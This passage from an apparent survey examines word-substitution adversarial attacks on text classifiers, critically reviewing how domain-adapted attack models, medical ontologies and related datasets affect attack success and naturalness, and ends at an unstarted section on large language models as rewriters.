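|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical abstracts, chemical–protein relations | 89.5 | 89.9 | Sounack and colleagues |
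| Clinical notes, patients' conditions | 48.4 | 58.1 | Sounack and colleagues |
| US Supreme Court opinions, subject | 65.3 | 67.5 | Stammbach |
| Software developers' text, 20 tasks | 70.9 | 73.5 | Peña and Herbold |
| English biomedical text, 11 tasks | 74.9 | 77.3 | Touchent and de la Clergerie |
| French biomedical text, 8 tasks | 56.7 | 58.9 | Touchent and de la Clergerie |

Most gains are between two and three points. Stammbach notes that the gains on legal text are about as large as those earlier researchers found with BERT, so a 500-fold increase in general text has not removed the gap. *Patent Language Model Pretraining with ModernBERT* (2025) also reports that a model trained on patent text was more accurate on patents than ModernBERT itself.

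The contrast between abstracts and clinical notes suggests that a domain is now distant when little of its text is public. Biomedical abstracts are public, and ModernBERT has probably learned from many of them, although its developers have not published the details of its training text. Hospitals keep their notes private, so a general model has seen few of them. A larger model can partly make up for this lack of exposure. The large version of ModernBERT scored 58.3 on the clinical notes without any medical training, slightly above the adapted base model, and further training took it to 60.8.

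Touchent and de la Clergerie found that models learn more if they spend most of the further training predicting the next word and then return to predicting hidden words. In the base models, this added 2.8 points in French but only 0.3 to 0.5 in English. Their explanation is that ModernBERT, the English model, had probably seen biomedical text already, whereas ModernCamemBERT had learned from general French web pages. Even so, training only to predict hidden words helped about equally in both languages, so the English model still had something to learn.

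Two of the legal results concern predicting hidden words, which is closer to what an attack model does. Stammbach tested models on filling in missing legal terms. Training on US opinions made the large model better at US legal terms and the names of US crimes, but worse at terms from the European Court of Human Rights, so "law" is evidently too broad a category for choosing an attack model's training text. Litvak and colleagues trained a Russian version of ModernBERT on legislation, and its loss on court decisions fell from 0.775 to 0.665 with excerpts of up to 512 tokens. Its score at marking legal entities went from 99.85 to 99.82, but it had almost no room to improve because 99.95% of the entities in the test had already appeared in the labelled training data.

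Further training can also lower a model's score. The large ModernBERT dropped from 72.4 to 69.0 on software text, though the 16 models that Peña and Herbold tested gained an average of 1.9 points for an equal amount of training text. Models that started with low scores gained the most. Few of the differences were consistent enough across tasks to count as decisive, and Peña and Herbold suggest that broad general training may already be enough for this kind of text.

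None of these newer studies measured the gap for film reviews. It may well be small for a model like ModernBERT, because reviews are plentiful on the public web. But BAE and BERT-Attack take their replacement words from BERT, which was trained on much less varied text than RoBERTa, so BERT's gap is probably wider than the one measured for RoBERTa in 2020.

### Large language models

The case for further training is weaker for large language models that generate text. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) compared ten medical models with the general models they were built from, choosing the best prompt for each model separately. On questions about clinical notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model did significantly better in 26.7% of comparisons and significantly worse in 56.7%.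 On questions of medical knowledge, the medical models scored higher after further training on the task itself, but by only 1.6 points on average.

Jeong and colleagues suggest that the general models may already have learned from the same medical literature. The choice of training text probably matters as well. Developers who disclosed theirs had mostly used journal articles, guidelines and question sets, which read very differently from a doctor's notes. Sounack and colleagues trained on actual notes and saw a large gain on them, though with a much smaller type of model. Peña and Herbold adapted two Llama 3.2 models to software text, and the scores hardly changed, with the larger model going from 74.6 to 74.4.

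*Baichuan-M1* (2025), which describes a Chinese medical model, reports that when well-trained general models were trained further, it was hard to improve their medical ability without losing general ability. This matters less to an attacker, who needs suitable words for one kind of text and can accept a model that is worse at everything else.

A model's wording may also change sooner than its knowledge. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) adapted eight Qwen models to German medical text and tested each at 18 points during training. The mix of tokens in the models' answers had made 90% of its eventual shift after a median of 1.9 billion training tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for 90% of the gain in accuracy on medical questions. The estimates for individual models were imprecise, and these models write whole answers instead of filling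 gaps. If masked models behave the same way, an attack model could pick up a domain's vocabulary well before it learned which of those words would make a sentence true.

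## Attack models trained on related reviews: the controlled comparison

A lower loss on film reviews does not guarantee better replacement words. To test whether further training improves an attack, Zhang and colleagues trained BERT further on text related to the victim's, used it as the attack model, and scored the altered texts for naturalness and meaning. They also gave BERT a second kind of training, meant to keep it from changing a sentence's meaning. The full method succeeded on 65.4% of MR reviews against a BERT victim, compared with 56.4% for BAE. Training on related text alone made the altered reviews more natural but hardly changed the success rate.

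### Choosing the related text

Zhang and colleagues wanted text from the victim's domain but avoided the victim's own training set because they expected training on it to weaken the attack. They pair IMDB reviews with a victim trained on MR, and SNLI with a victim trained on MNLI. SNLI and MNLI are collections of sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The attack model learns to predict hidden words in the related text, as in domain-adaptive pre-training.

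IMDB and MR are both about films. SNLI and MNLI share a task more than a domain, because SNLI's sentences mostly describe everyday scenes in photographs, while MNLI's come from many kinds of writing and speech. The IMDB and MR results are therefore the better test of domain training.

The paper also suggests SST-2 as related text for an MR victim, which would be a mistake. SST-2 is the two-label version of a collection built from MR's 10,662 sentences (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013, *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*). An attack model trained on it would therefore be trained on the victim's training data, and perhaps on the reviews it was about to alter. Because of this overlap, the results on MR and SST-2 are not independent evidence, although the paper lists them as separate datasets. The paper does not specify the related text for victims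 trained on IMDB, SST-2 or SNLI.

### Training the model to separate synonyms from antonyms

A model that has learned the vocabulary of film reviews could still replace "top" with "bottom", because both words are common in such reviews. To address this problem, Zhang and colleagues used contrastive training, which moves a model's vectors for similar sentences closer together and those for different sentences further apart.

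The researchers made two altered copies of each training sentence. In one copy, they replaced about 20% of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with synonyms, more general terms or related forms of the same word, all from WordNet. In the other, they replaced the same words with antonyms. They changed so few words because an attack also changes only a few.

For sentence i in a batch of N sentences, the loss is

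L_i = −ln( exp(f(h_i, h_i⁺)/τ) / Σ_j [ exp(f(h_i, h_j⁺)/τ) + exp(f(h_i, h_j⁻)/τ) ] )

h_i is the model's vector for the original sentence, h_i⁺ its vector for the synonym copy and h_i⁻ its vector for the antonym copy. f is cosine similarity, τ is fixed at 0.05, and the sum runs over all N sentences in the batch. The loss is low when the original is much closer to its own synonym copy than to its antonym copy or to the altered copies of other sentences.

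In an invented example with a batch of one sentence, the original has a similarity of 0.90 to the synonym copy and 0.85 to the antonym copy, so the loss is ln(1 + e^−1), or about 0.31. If training pushes the antonym copy down to 0.70, the loss falls to ln(1 + e^−4), or about 0.02. Dividing by 0.05 multiplies every difference in similarity by 20, so training strongly favors separating two sentences that differ by one word.

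The formula comes from *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021), which used it to train general-purpose sentence vectors. The pairs came from sentences that people had written for natural language inference, with a sentence that followed from the original as the positive example and one that contradicted it as the negative example. Adding the contradictions raised the model's correlation with human similarity ratings from 84.9 to 86.2, on a scale up to 100.

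A model may learn less from copies made by swapping words. In separate tests without labelled pairs, Gao and colleagues trained a model to match each sentence with a version of itself. The correlation was 82.5 when the two versions had the same words and differed only in random noise inside the network. It fell to 77.4 when they replaced one word with a synonym, and to 62.2 when BERT replaced 15% of the words. BERT's substitutes evidently made poor paraphrases, which is also the weakness of BERT-based attacks.

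It is not obvious how contrastive training helps an attack that masks the original word. A model may have learned to separate "good" from "bad", but the mask hides which of them appeared in "the food was ____". The model has to rely on the rest of the sentence, which often reveals whether the reviewer liked the food. The training also affects word predictions only indirectly, since the loss applies to sentence vectors and not to the ranked list of candidate words.

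The antonym part of the training also does not deal directly with out-of-domain words. "Finances" is not an antonym of "performances", and most nouns have no antonym.

### Alternating the two kinds of training

The simplest way to combine the two kinds of training is to add their losses and minimize the sum. Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes the model too sensitive to changes in meaning and domain. Its candidate words become too similar, so the attack paraphrases the review without fooling the classifier.

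They alternated the losses instead. They split the contrastive examples and the related text into T parts each. In each of T cycles, the model trained on the next part of the contrastive examples, then on the next part of the related text. They expected the switching to introduce enough variation to keep the candidates diverse.

The success rate rose with the number of cycles, T, up to 32 and then began to fall. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model trains too little with few cycles and too much with many. This explanation does not fit their description of the procedure, in which T determines how finely they divide the examples, not how many the model learns from.

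Alternatively, long stretches of one kind of training may undo some of the other, especially when T is small. When T is very large, the model switches so often that alternating is almost the same as adding the losses. This would explain the poorer results at both ends, but it doesn't predict where the best value lies.

They varied T while attacking a BERT victim on MR, the same setting they used to compare alternating with adding. If they picked the best T from those runs, part of alternation's advantage may come from the tuning.

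### The attack against its rivals

Zhang and colleagues compared their attack with four earlier ones on five datasets. They attacked three victims on each dataset: BERT, a smaller version called DistilBERT, and an older kind of network called a BiLSTM. They set a limit of 300 queries per text on IMDB and 75 on the other datasets. The results for the BERT victim on MR were:

| Attack | Success rate | Queries per text | Words changed |
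|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 51.8% | 62.4 | 16.0% |
| BERT-Attack | 55.4% | 58.6 | 12.2% |
| BAE | 56.4% | 63.9 | 13.5% |
| TextFooler | 63.4% | 58.4 | 20.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 65.4% | 57.6 | 11.8% |

BAE is the most informative comparison because it also masks words and fills the gaps with BERT. Across all 15 combinations of dataset and victim model, the new attack's success rate averaged 10.8 points higher than BAE's. TextFooler has no language model, so domain mismatch cannot affect it in the same way. The new attack beat TextFooler by only 2 points on MR, but changed little more than half as many words.

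TextFooler did better than the attack against the BiLSTM on SST-2, by 76.0% to 75.4%, and tied with it against BERT on SNLI, at 92.9%, although Zhang and colleagues claim that the attack outperformed its rivals in every setting. Its average advantage over the best rival in each setting was 2.3 points. They put it at 3%, without explaining how they calculated it. Three settings account for about 60% of the total advantage: DistilBERT on MR, and BERT and DistilBERT on IMDB.

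A further problem with the IMDB results is that several attacks, including the new one, averaged more queries than the stated maximum of 300. PWWS averaged 397 against two of the victims. An average cannot exceed a limit that applies to every text, so the limit can't have worked as described. The largest advantage in the study, 10.3 points over TextFooler, is on IMDB.

### Unequal settings

An attack's success depends on its candidate list and filters as well as its language model. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) makes a similar point about search methods and criticises earlier comparisons, including TextFooler's, of attacks that had different constraints.

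Zhang and colleagues kept each rival's default settings and gave their own attack 20 candidates per word and a sentence-similarity threshold of 0.8. They ran the rivals with TextAttack and one other software library. In TextAttack, BAE has 50 candidates and a threshold of 0.936, which is stricter than the 0.8 in the original BAE paper. The library's developers raised it to compensate for a missing division by π in the code that BAE was based on. If Zhang and colleagues ran this version, BAE had to keep its sentences more similar to the originals than their own attack did.

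A long candidate list can also hurt the attack when queries are limited. An MR review has about 20 words, so ranking them takes about 20 of the 75 queries. Trying 50 candidates for one word could use nearly all the rest, although the filters remove some candidates before the attack tests them. With a list of 20, the attack can try candidates for at least two words.

The query limit may have lowered TextFooler's success rate more than BAE's. *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (2022) reports that TextFooler succeeded on 88.7% of MR reviews against a BERT victim, using an average of 115 queries. It changed 20.0% of the words, about the same as under the 75-query limit. In *LBA* (2026), which studies attacks on victims that return only a label, TextFooler's success rate on one dataset rose from 26% to 75% to 96% as the budget increased. Zhang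 and colleagues report that their attack stayed ahead on MR at the other budgets they tried. But the 65.4% was measured with few queries, and TextFooler can do much better with more.

BAE's figure seems typical for its usual settings. Its success rate works out at 57% in Singh and colleagues' later test on MR. It can do better under other settings. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) gave several attacks the same constraints and tested them on MR, under the name Rotten Tomatoes. BAE succeeded on 65.2% of the reviews and TextFooler on 67.7%, with about 50 queries each. Without any further training, BAE came within a fraction of a point of the success rate Zhang and colleagues reported for their trained model. This shows that a difference in settings could account for a gap of 9 points. It doesn't show that the training was useless, because the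 two experiments may have used different victims and filters.

### Attacking one classifier with texts made for another

An attacker who cannot freely query the victim classifier can prepare altered texts on a stand-in and hope that they also fool the victim. Zhang and colleagues tested this by taking texts that fooled BERT and giving them to DistilBERT and the BiLSTM. On MR, their texts fooled DistilBERT 31.0% of the time and the BiLSTM 18.6% of the time, compared with 24.5% and 13.9% for BAE, the best of the earlier attacks. The new attack led in all six tests, though its lead against DistilBERT on MNLI was only half a percentage point.

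A bad attack can also transfer to other classifiers. If a substitution turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one, every competent classifier should change its label. This might partly explain BAE's result, since its altered MR reviews had the lowest meaning score of the five attacks. It is a less likely explanation for the new attack, whose altered reviews had the highest score.

### What each kind of training contributed

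The comparison with BAE cannot separate the effect of related text from the effects of contrastive training and different settings. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes parts of a method one at a time. They attacked the BERT victim on MR with five versions of the attack model.

| Attack model's further training | Success rate | Naturalness | Meaning |
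|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4% | 0.164 | 0.654 |
| Hidden words, unrelated text (MNLI) | 57.1% | 0.141 | 0.677 |
| Hidden words, related text | 56.7% | 0.181 | 0.688 |
| Hidden words and contrastive, losses added | 60.6% | 0.179 | 0.848 |
| Hidden words and contrastive, losses alternated | 65.4% | 0.176 | 0.792 |

Both scores come from *AEON* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2022), a tool for checking altered texts. Two of its creators also worked on this attack. The naturalness score uses a language model, here RoBERTa, to estimate the probability of each word from the words around it, then combines the lowest probability with the average. The meaning score compares the original and altered texts as wholes, and also compares the few words around each change, so that one bad substitution counts for more. Higher is better on both scores.

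Training on related text raised naturalness from 0.164 to 0.181, while training on unrelated text lowered it to 0.141. The 0.040 difference between the two is large for this score, since all five attacks in the main comparison fell between 0.163 and 0.176 on the same victim and dataset. Both models had the same type of extra training, so the difference must come from the text they were trained on. This is the study's clearest evidence that related text helps an attack model choose words that fit.

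The same training barely changed the success rate, which went from 56.4% to 56.7%. Training on unrelated text raised it slightly more, to 57.1%. If the researchers attacked about 1,000 reviews, the standard error of the difference between two success rates would be about 2 percentage points, so neither increase would be distinguishable from zero. The paper does not report the number of reviews. It also reports no repeated runs, so we don't know how much the results would vary with a newly trained attack model.

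Training on related reviews also did little to preserve meaning. It raised the meaning score by 0.034, but training on unrelated text raised it two thirds as much. One would expect this if domain errors and changes of meaning are separate defects.

The success rates are evidence against a strong version of the selection argument, according to which out-of-domain words are especially good at fooling the victim. In the earlier invented example, 5 out-of-domain words among 50 candidates produced about 36% of the successes. Replacing those 5 with ordinary candidates would reduce the average number of successful words per list from 2.8 to 2.0. If the real effect were that large, training on related text should have noticeably weakened the attack, but it did not. A smaller effect is still possible, because an attack can make up for some lost candidates by moving on to another word in the review.

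Garg and Ramakrishnan suspected that BAE performs poorly against BERT victims because the attack model and the victim started from the same parameters. Training on MNLI, which is unrelated text, moves the attack model away from that starting point but raised the success rate by no more than 0.7 points, which suggests that moving away is not enough to help. The full method's advantage over BAE was also about as large against the BiLSTM, which is not derived from BERT, as against BERT.

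Adding contrastive training to training on related text raised success by 3.9 points, which was most of the total improvement, and raised the meaning score by 0.160. Success may have risen because candidates closer in meaning to the original are more likely to pass the similarity filter, which gives the attack more words to try. But the ablation did not test contrastive training alone. It might have reached 65% success without any related text, or the two kinds of training might work only in combination.

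Alternating the losses raised success by another 4.8 points, but the meaning score fell from 0.848 to 0.792. Some of the additional successes may therefore be reviews whose sentiment really changed, in which case the victim's new label would be correct. Zhang and colleagues mention asking people to rate the altered texts for meaning and naturalness, which could settle this, but they report no ratings.

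### Two doubts about the ablation

The related text is given as MR for the ablation but as IMDB for the main experiments. This may be a slip, with "MR" standing for the task in general. If the ablation did use MR, the attack model learned from the victim's own dataset, which the same paper advises against, and the ablation didn't test a separate related corpus. The full method's result is the same in the ablation as in the main comparison, which supposedly used IMDB, so the versions in the ablation may also have learned from different text from each other.

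The figures for the untrained model are also suspicious. Its success rate and meaning score are identical to BAE's in the main comparison, and its naturalness score differs by only 0.001. It may be BAE, with BAE's own settings. In that case, the model trained on related text would also have had a shorter candidate list than the untrained one, and perhaps a looser similarity filter. A looser filter usually makes an attack more successful, so it could have hidden a drop in success caused by the training.

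Comparing the versions trained on related and unrelated text avoids this second problem, provided that both versions had the same settings. The comparison supports the gain in naturalness and shows no gain in success. It still depends on a single training run for each version and on knowing which reviews the model learned from.

### Three lists of candidates for "performances"

Zhang and colleagues also list the ten most likely words that three attack models gave for "performances" in the Roussillon review.

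| Attack model | Ten most likely candidates |
|---|---|
| BAE | performance, time, credit, work, role, performances, impression, experience, job, billing |
| Losses added | performance, job, role, award, oscar, career, performances, title, awards, debut |
| Losses alternated | characters, actors, effects, scenes, films, acting, performances, movies, director, directing |

The alternated model's words are the most clearly about films. BAE's list contains general words such as "time" and "experience", but hardly any that belong to another subject. The paper singles out "billing" as out of domain, presumably in the sense of invoicing. But in show business, billing is the order and prominence of performers' names on a poster, so the word could easily occur in a film review.

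"Finances" is not on BAE's list, so the attack presumably found it among its 40 lower-ranked candidates. The similarity filter may have had no effect, because TextAttack's version of BAE skips it for texts shorter than 15 words, and this review has nine. According to the library's notes, which are based on correspondence with one of BAE's creators, the original program also accepted almost any change to such short texts. Searching fewer candidates or applying the filter to short reviews might therefore prevent some of these errors without further training.

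The new attack finally chose "script", which is missing from that attack's own top ten too, so it must have come from the lower half of the list of 20. The ungrammatical "the script are immaculate" is not surprising, because singular words such as "director" rank high even though "are" follows the gap.

BAE's list has a stranger grammatical problem, since nine of its ten words are singular and BERT is usually good at using a visible verb to choose between singular and plural. The list may not have come from exactly this gap, or the program may have processed it in a way the paper does not describe. Either way, it is weak evidence about what an untrained model would suggest here.

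The model trained on the sum of the two losses produces mostly words about careers and prizes. Zhang and colleagues consider this list too narrow and credit the variety of the alternated list for its higher success rate. But some of the more varied words change the review's meaning. "Effects", "scenes" and "movies" all belong in a film review, yet none of them means "performances". Praising a film's effects is different from praising its acting, even if a reader would still call the review positive.

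The attack's other published example changed "the top japanese animations" to "the high japanese animations". Unlike BERT-Attack's version, this doesn't reverse the compliment, but it isn't something a reviewer would write.

### Later work

Later papers on text attacks, including *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024), cite this study, but no independent group appears to have repeated its ablation. No one seems to have run the missing version with contrastive training alone.

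Researchers have mostly tried to improve naturalness in other ways. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) uses large language models to address the same problem, that word-level attacks often produce texts that are unnatural or have changed in meaning. *Adversarial Text Generation with Dynamic Contextual Perturbation* (2025) introduces an attack that repeatedly revises a text, taking account of context from whole paragraphs and documents. Its objective balances fooling the victim against keeping the text natural.

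*A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* also trains the attack model further, but with a reward for fooling the victim within the constraints instead of the vocabulary of a related corpus. The trained model succeeded on 85.5% of the Rotten Tomatoes reviews with 48 queries each, about 20 percentage points more than BAE under the same constraints. An untrained attack with a more exhaustive search did about as well, but needed an average of 976 queries.

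The same paper tested the attacks on Financial PhraseBank, a collection of sentences from financial news. BAE succeeded on 60.4% of the texts and TextFooler on 50.9%, whereas TextFooler had done better on film reviews. BAE's general-purpose BERT had no special training in finance, yet BAE still beat TextFooler, which uses no language model. These success rates do not measure how many of BAE's substitutions a financial journalist would have found odd.

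## Medical text and other ways to supply domain knowledge

Further pre-training adds domain knowledge to the attack model itself. An attacker can also keep a general model and get the knowledge from other sources, such as a medical dictionary, word embeddings built on specialist text, or labelled reviews of similar products. The need is clearest in medicine, where there are many drug names that BERT cannot propose.

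### Drug and disease names from ontologies

*BBAEG* (Mondal, 2021) attacks classifiers that decide whether a text mentions an adverse drug event, meaning harm from a medicine. The texts come from medical case reports (the ADE corpus) and tweets. One ADE sentence reads "Successful challenge with clozapine in a history of pulmonary eosinophilia ailment". Clozapine is an antipsychotic, and pulmonary eosinophilia is a build-up of certain white blood cells in the lungs. BAE, using general BERT, changed "clozapine" to "hydrochloride" and "pulmonary eosinophilia" to "pulmonary disease".

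Unlike "finances" in a film review, these substitutes come from the right domain. "Hydrochloride" is a pharmaceutical word, so a check for out-of-domain vocabulary might well accept it. But it refers to the salt form in which many drugs are sold, and the altered sentence no longer names any drug. "Pulmonary disease" is correct but far less specific than the original term. A masked model that fills one gap with one token is unlikely to find another name for either the drug or the disease.

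BBAEG gets those names from ontologies, structured catalogues of a field's terms. A program first marks the drugs and diseases in the text and links them to entries in DrugBank, a drug database, or MeSH, a standard vocabulary of medical subjects. The attack then ranks words by deleting each in turn, as BAE does. If a word belongs to a marked name, the attack replaces the whole name with a synonym from the ontology. For any other word, it takes the ten best suggestions from general BERT and filters them by part of speech and sentence similarity. In the example, "clozapine" became "clozapinum", its Latin name, and "pulmonary eosinophilia" became "Loeffler Syndrome".

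Mondal tested six victims, including BioBERT, a version of BERT trained further on biomedical papers. BBAEG reduced accuracy more than BAE did in 11 of the 12 combinations of victim and dataset. The table gives the results for BioBERT and general BERT.

| Victim and texts | Before attack | TextFooler | BAE | BBAEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT, tweets | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| BioBERT, ADE | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
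| BERT, tweets | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| BERT, ADE | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The 11-point gap for BioBERT on tweets is unusually large. BBAEG's average advantage over BAE across all 12 combinations is a little under 6 points.

It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from the ontologies, because BBAEG has other methods that BAE lacks. When no synonym flips the label, it misspells the word by rearranging two characters or adding symbols, turning "clozapine" into "clpazoine". If that fails, it writes numbers out as words. When Mondal tested the parts separately on two victim models, synonyms alone lowered accuracy by about 35 points on average, and rearranging characters alone lowered it by about 38. The synonym figure combines ontology terms with BERT's suggestions, so none of these results isolates the effect of the medical synonyms.

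The naturalness ratings are better evidence. Two biomedical experts rated 100 altered texts from each attack on each dataset, on a scale of 1 to 5. On the ADE corpus, TextFooler averaged 3.55, BAE 3.89 and BBAEG 4.56. On tweets, BBAEG's lead over BAE was smaller (4.23 to 3.95). The experts found misspelled texts less natural than texts with synonyms, so misspelling should have lowered BBAEG's score. Its lead probably comes from the medical names, perhaps with some help from the rewritten numbers, which the experts also found natural. The experts gave the original label to 90% of BBAEG's altered ADE texts, compared with 84% of BAE's. But Mondal's definition of naturalness included similarity to the original text, so the score partly measures how well the meaning was preserved.

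An ontology can still supply a name that doctors would not normally use. BBAEG changed "clozapine for schizophrenia" to "Clozapinum for dementia Praecox". The substitution is medically defensible, but it does not sound like a modern case report, because psychiatrists had largely abandoned the term "dementia praecox" by the time clozapine reached patients in the 1970s.

Medical synonyms do not always mislead a model. *On Adversarial Examples for Biomedical NLP Tasks* (2020) tested synonym replacement separately from spelling errors. On a sentence-similarity task, models did better on texts with synonyms than on the originals. The paper suggests that the replacements sometimes made the wording of the two sentences more alike. That explanation would not apply to a classifier that reads one text at a time, but the result is a reason not to assume that synonyms explain BBAEG's success.

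Experts can also write a dictionary by hand. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) used 247 terms validated by radiologists, including multi-word phrases. It changed the content of reports to test whether the changes reached the summaries for patients, so many of the pairs are not synonyms. One pair replaces "adenoma", a benign tumour, with "adenocarcinoma", a cancer. Both words are normal in a radiology report, so a dictionary can keep an attack within its domain while changing the diagnosis.

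### Word embeddings built on domain text

Ontologies exist for drugs and diseases but not for most subjects. *A Textual Adversarial Attack Scheme for Domain-Specific Models* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead builds word embeddings from text in the victim's domain. One source of text was a collection of tweets about four South African banks. Embeddings place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, so a word's neighbours depend on the text. In general writing, "charge" might be close to "accusation", while in tweets about banks it should be closer to "fee". The attack adds the neighbours from the domain embeddings to those from general embeddings and searches the larger set.

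Dong and colleagues argue that attacks with general candidate words are much less effective against domain-specific classifiers, and they report significant improvements with their own method. But they changed the source of the candidates, the number of candidates, and the search method all at once. Their search keeps several partly altered texts at each step, which can raise the success rate without any domain knowledge. A fair test would add an equal number of general candidates instead and use the same search.

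Mondal's results also give some reason to doubt the premise. BAE lowered BioBERT's accuracy by 38 points on tweets and 39 on the ADE corpus, compared with 33 and 25 for general BERT. Biomedical pre-training therefore did not protect the victim from an attack with a general model. However, all the victims were trained on the same medical task, so this comparison only tests the effect of their pre-training.

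Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training*, used embeddings from biomedical papers in one of their attacks, TextBugger, which changes both spelling and words. Their word-level attacks lowered the scores of four biomedical models by an average of 18.9 points across five tasks. Character-level changes, which need no medical vocabulary, lowered them by 21 points. The study did not compare biomedical embeddings with general ones, so it shows that these models are vulnerable but not that domain embeddings make an attack stronger.

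Domain embeddings, like TextFooler's, give a word the same vector in every sentence. They can also place opposites close together, because the two words often appear in similar contexts. Training on more domain text would not necessarily separate "benign" from "malignant".

### Learning which words to change

An attacker can also use domain data to learn which words affect a classifier's predictions. In *Explain2Attack*, Hossam, Le and colleagues (2020) trained a network called a selector on a labelled dataset similar to the victim's. The selector picks a few words from each review, and a second classifier predicts the label from those words alone. The two are trained together, so the selector learns to pick words that reveal the label. The attacker then discards the second classifier and uses the selector's scores to rank the words in new reviews. This replaces the step in which TextFooler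 queries the victim about every word.

The reduction in queries was modest. Against a BERT victim on IMDB, the average number of queries fell from 981 to 874, and accuracy after the attack was 11.3%, compared with 11.9% for TextFooler. On the much shorter MR reviews, the average rose slightly, from 182 to 184. The attack also changed more words than TextFooler in all eight settings, probably because the selector's ranking fits the particular victim less well than a ranking obtained by querying it directly.

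The best related dataset for the BERT victim on IMDB was Yelp, which contains business reviews, although the researchers also had film reviews from Amazon. Words like "excellent" and "boring" reveal a reviewer's opinion in both film and business reviews, so the ranking may need little knowledge of the subject. Yelp may also have come out best partly by chance, since Hossam and colleagues reported whichever related dataset worked best for each victim.

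Choosing the right word to replace does not help to find a good replacement. Explain2Attack still takes its candidate replacements from general embeddings. It changed "what this movie thinks it is about" to "what this cinematography concepts it is about", which makes no sense even though "cinematography" is a film word.

A follow-up, *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks using Target Information* (Hossam, Le and colleagues, 2021), trained the selector on the victim's own outputs instead of the related dataset's labels. Against one victim on IMDB, this changed accuracy after the attack from 0.59% to 0.57%, or to 0.56% using outputs for 5,000 of the victim's test reviews. These differences are negligible, but the earlier attack had left almost no accuracy to remove. Query counts had more room to improve, and most fell, though in one setting the average rose from 440 to 653. These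 averages exclude the queries needed to train the selector.

Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, went further and learned the replacements as well. They ran a modified TextFooler on IMDB reviews containing 200 frequent words and recorded every substitution that helped to flip a label. Each substitution then received a score:

score = C + L + F − S ± ε

C is the drop in the victim's confidence, L is an estimate of how much the substitution itself contributed, and F is the number of times the substitution flipped the label, divided by the number of times the attack replaced the original word with any word. S is meant to penalise changes in meaning, and ε adjusts the score based on the results of earlier attacks. The published definition of S seems to have the wrong sign. It subtracts the similarity without the substitution from the similarity with it,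 which normally gives a negative number, so subtracting S would reward a change in meaning. The mistake may be only in the paper, not in the program.

The best version succeeded on 99.7% of IMDB reviews with an average of 27.5 queries per review, while Explain2Attack succeeded on 99.4% with an average of 39.3. With a dictionary learned from a different BERT model, the best version still succeeded on 99.3%. But these query counts exclude the many queries used to build the dictionary, and they depend heavily on the set-up. TextFooler, for example, needed 107 queries per review in this comparison but 981 in the earlier Explain2Attack experiments.

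Enhos and colleagues built and tested the dictionary on IMDB, so this method uses the same kind of data as the victim classifier. They drew the practice reviews from the full collection, so some may also have been in the test. The "transfer" results are for a different model in the same domain.

The dictionary records substitutions that fool a classifier, which are not necessarily ones a reviewer would write. One entry replaces "brilliant" with "brainy". Five English teachers gave the original label to an average of 95.6 of 100 altered texts, but rated the texts' similarity to the originals at only 3.6 out of 5 and often called them "clunky" or "unnatural". In a separate check of 500 altered sentences, many improbable ones did not fool the classifier and some fluent ones did, so awkward wording alone does not explain the attack's success.

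### Whole texts from a neighbouring domain

*Learn2Weight* (Datta, 2022) studied an attacker who cannot query the victim classifier. The attacker trains a stand-in classifier on reviews of another kind of product, alters some of those reviews until the stand-in misclassifies them, and sends them to the victim. For example, a classifier of book reviews might receive altered reviews of baby products. The entire text comes from another domain, whereas BAE inserts a few words from another domain into a text from the victim's own.

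Datta used Amazon reviews with victims for books, magazines and baby products. The table gives each victim's accuracy, with ranges over three neighbouring domains.

| Victim | Own domain, unaltered | Own domain, altered | Other domains, unaltered | Other domains, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.65–0.75 | 0.40–0.42 |
| Magazines | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.66–0.74 | 0.34–0.38 |
| Baby products | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.62–0.67 | 0.37–0.40 |

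The attack lowered accuracy below 0.5, the level expected from random guessing. Unfamiliar subject matter would normally lower accuracy no further than 0.5, so the alterations that worked against the surrogate model must also have worked against the target classifier.

Much of the damage still comes from the change of domain. The book classifier lost between 13 and 23 points on unaltered reviews of other products. It lost another 23 to 35 points when those reviews were altered, compared with 36 points within its own domain. All three victims lost more in total on altered reviews from other domains than on altered reviews from their own, but the alterations themselves were not clearly more effective. This comparison is approximate because the attack used only reviews that the stand-in had classified correctly, while the figures for unaltered text cover all reviews.

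Datta reports that more similar domains made stronger attacks, but the differences among neighbouring domains are only a few points, and reviews from the victim's own domain, the most similar of all, produced the weakest attack. The safer conclusion is that these classifiers make more mistakes on unfamiliar text. This indirectly supports the idea that an out-of-domain word is more likely to flip a label, though a whole review about prams is a much larger change than a single out-of-place noun.

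Many of the altered reviews were also badly written. In one, a child who was "4 months old" became "4 weeks senior".

Datta's defence, Learn2Weight, adjusts the victim classifier's parameters for each input text. The defender makes ten artificial domains by altering the victim's training data, trains a version of the classifier on each, and records how its parameters change. A second network learns to predict those changes from the text. Learn2Weight raised the magazine and baby-product classifiers' accuracy on the attacks to between 0.74 and 0.84, while training them on ordinary adversarial examples gave between 0.56 and 0.66.

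These defended classifiers did better on altered reviews from other domains than the undefended ones did on unaltered reviews from those domains. Learn2Weight therefore seems to help the classifier with unfamiliar subjects in general, as well as with the alterations.

### Large language models as rewriters

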